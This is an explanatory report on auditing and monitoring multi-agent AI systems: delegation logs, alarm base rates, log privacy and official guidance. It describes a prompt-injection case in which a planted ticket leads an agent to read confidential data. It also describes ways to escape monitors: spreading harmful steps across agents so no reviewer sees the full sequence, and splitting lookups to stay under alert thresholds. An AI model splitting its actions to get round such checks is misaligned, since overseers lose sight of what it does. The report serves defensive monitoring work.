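Delegation can make a harmful action look ordinary in the log. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the second agent read the confidential ticket with the administrator's legitimate rights. A record of the full delegation chain would list the administrator and both agents, but not the attacker, who delegated nothing and only wrote the text of another ticket. To find the attacker, an investigator needs to know which tickets the agents had read before the action, which is another use for the context receipt.

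The Agentic AI Foundation suggests recording four things at each handover: which agent owned the task, what it passed on, whether the second agent inherited its permissions, and whether the first agent checked the result. It also recommends giving each sub-agent a separate trace with a link to its parent. The parent's trace then stays short enough to serve as an index to the whole task.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how harmful behaviour can be spread over several agents. In one example, agent A's screen shows three tools and agent B's shows four, but no screen shows the full sequence of eleven tools. The other four presumably belong to work that B starts further down the chain. A person who approves A's request or reviews B's log sees only a part of the sequence, and that part looks reasonable. Trace viewers can hide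 more by collapsing many operations into a single line such as "Analyze data".

Thresholds for single agents have a similar weakness. Suppose an alert goes off when an agent looks up more than 100 vendors' bank details in an hour. Twenty agents that each look up 50 would collect 1,000 without triggering it. Counting by user or trace would catch this if all the lookups belong to one task. An attacker who spreads them over many tasks would avoid that count too, but a limit on total lookups in the vendor database would still catch them.

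The paper by Nguyen and colleagues lists possible threats but does not measure how often they occur. A language model generated about 1,700 candidates, an expert with an industry certification reviewed them, and the final list has 193. The paper is therefore useful for planning tests, but its repeated claim that multi-agent systems make a risk much worse needs separate evidence.

### How many alarms are real

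Software can search the records for calls that look unusual. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If p is the share of calls that are bad, d the share of bad calls the detector catches, and f the share of harmless calls it flags by mistake, then

share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose 10 of a million calls are bad, and a detector catches 99% of bad calls and flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it raises 9.9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 330 hours to check them all.

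| Detector and calls examined | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls, 1% false alarms | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| All calls, 0.01% false alarms | 9.9 | about 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Only 2,000 payment calls, 1% false alarms | 9.9 | about 20 | 1 in 3 |

Catching every bad call instead of 99% of them would hardly change these figures. Reducing false alarms helps far more, and so does monitoring only the calls where an attack would do the most harm. The last row assumes that all ten bad calls are payments, but a company that monitored only payments would miss data theft.

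Detectors that researchers have tested on agents fall well short of a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner caught 44% of attack scenarios and flagged 7.2% of genuine tool descriptions. At those rates, if one description in a thousand were malicious, about one in 160 of the scanner's rejections would be correct. The scanner was deliberately simple, so a more sophisticated one should do better, but the rarity of malicious descriptions would still reduce the share of its rejections that were correct.

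Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a detection rate of 92% in Malla and Siby's experiment, but that rate alone doesn't show how many of its alarms would be real in normal work, because that also depends on how often the model flags harmless pages. The company monitoring in Eykholt and colleagues' tests flagged none of the malicious activity.

The proportion of attacks in a test also affects how many of a detector's alarms are real. If half the calls in a test are attacks, 99% of the alarms from the detector in the table are real. At the company above, one in a thousand of the same detector's alarms would be real.

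Alerts based on a known value are easier to keep accurate than alerts based on unusual behaviour. A payment with no trace, a call to a server outside the allowlist, or a tool definition that doesn't match its pinned hash is nearly always worth investigating. The NSA also lists repeated or malformed requests, authorization failures and unexpected tool calls as warning signs. It recommends sending these records to the organisation's existing security monitoring system, where staff can compare them with other events.

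For everything else, the Agentic AI Foundation suggests that people review selected runs, such as those with effects outside the company, permission changes, repeated retries or a missing verification step. Successful runs belong in that selection too, because monitoring only the outcome can miss flaws in how the agent reached it. The guide cites AgentLens, a study of coding agents, which classified 10.7% of the passing runs in its sample as lucky because the agent had, for example, retried blindly or skipped a check.

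### Privacy and storage

A complete record of an agent's work contains suppliers' emails, employees' requests and sometimes passwords, so an attacker who steals the log may get more than any single agent could have given them. The NSA advises organisations to record exact parameters and identities in their own logs. MCP's logging rules ban credentials and personal information, but they apply to messages a server sends to a client, so the two don't strictly conflict. A company that follows the NSA's advice has to protect its logs as carefully as the original data.

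OpenTelemetry describes three options for the content of calls: don't record it (the default), record it on the spans, or store it separately and put only a reference on the spans. It recommends the third for production systems with sensitive data or high volumes, because the company can then limit who reads the content. For example, an engineer looking for a slow tool would see the trace but not the invoice sent in the call.

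The Agentic AI Foundation advises removing sensitive data before it leaves the agent's own environment, and capturing full content only for sampled runs, failures or debugging. That suits most work but records too little about payments. A fraudulent payment may go through without an error and fall outside the sample, and the company could not reconstruct it without the call's arguments. Keeping complete arguments for a few consequential tools, and only hashes or references for the rest, makes more sense.

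Storing the full content takes much more space than storing only the basic records. If agents complete 100,000 tasks a day with ten tool calls each, the basic records take 2 gigabytes a day at 2 kilobytes per call, or 360 gigabytes in 180 days. If each task also involves 150,000 tokens of text, at about four bytes per token, the full content adds 60 gigabytes a day, or almost 11 terabytes in 180 days. Recording the model's input at every step would take even more, because each input repeats the earlier conversation.

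Separate storage also lets the company delete an employee's personal data without breaking the hash chain. Deleting data from a chained record would break the chain, so the record can instead contain only a keyed hash of the data, which stays in place when the company deletes the data itself.

### What official bodies ask for

The NSA published its guidance on MCP in May 2026, mainly for US national security systems, the defence department and its contractors. The document presents its measures as recommendations, so it does not by itself bind anyone. Besides logging, sandboxing and reviewing servers, it advises organisations to:

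- check arguments against the situation in which the tool will run as well as against the schema;
- sign individual messages, with an expiry time and protection against replay;
- treat every tool's output as untrusted input for the next step;
- keep track of known vulnerabilities in MCP software and install fixes.

Signed messages would strengthen the log, because the finance agent could show that a request was signed with the assistant's key. MCP has no built-in message signing and relies on encrypted connections, which leave no lasting proof of who sent a message. The NSA's guidance, written for the November 2025 version of MCP, advises tracing actions "across sessions". MCP no longer has sessions, so following this advice now requires a trace or task identifier.

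For agents in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from April 2026 that it lists under Australia's Cyber Security Centre. This guidance is also not legally binding.

OWASP publishes lists of risks for agents and for MCP, which companies can use as checklists. Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks with their own list of 193 threats and ranked OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative first, with 65.3% coverage. That corresponds to an average score of 1.96, slightly below the two that the paper treats as the minimum. The scale appears to run from one to three. If so, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. Since the researchers also wrote the list of threats, the ranking shows how closely each framework matches their list, not how well it prevents attacks.

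NIST, the US standards institute, offers a framework for managing AI risks. Organisations don't have to follow it or OWASP's lists unless a contract or another rule requires them to. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues responded to a 2026 NIST request for information, so NIST was still gathering views on agent security that year.

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably fall outside this category.

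The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies should check the amended text for the date that applies to their systems. Article 12 does not specifically require a record of the delegation chain, so a company could keep compliant logs and still be unable to tell which agent's request led to a decision.
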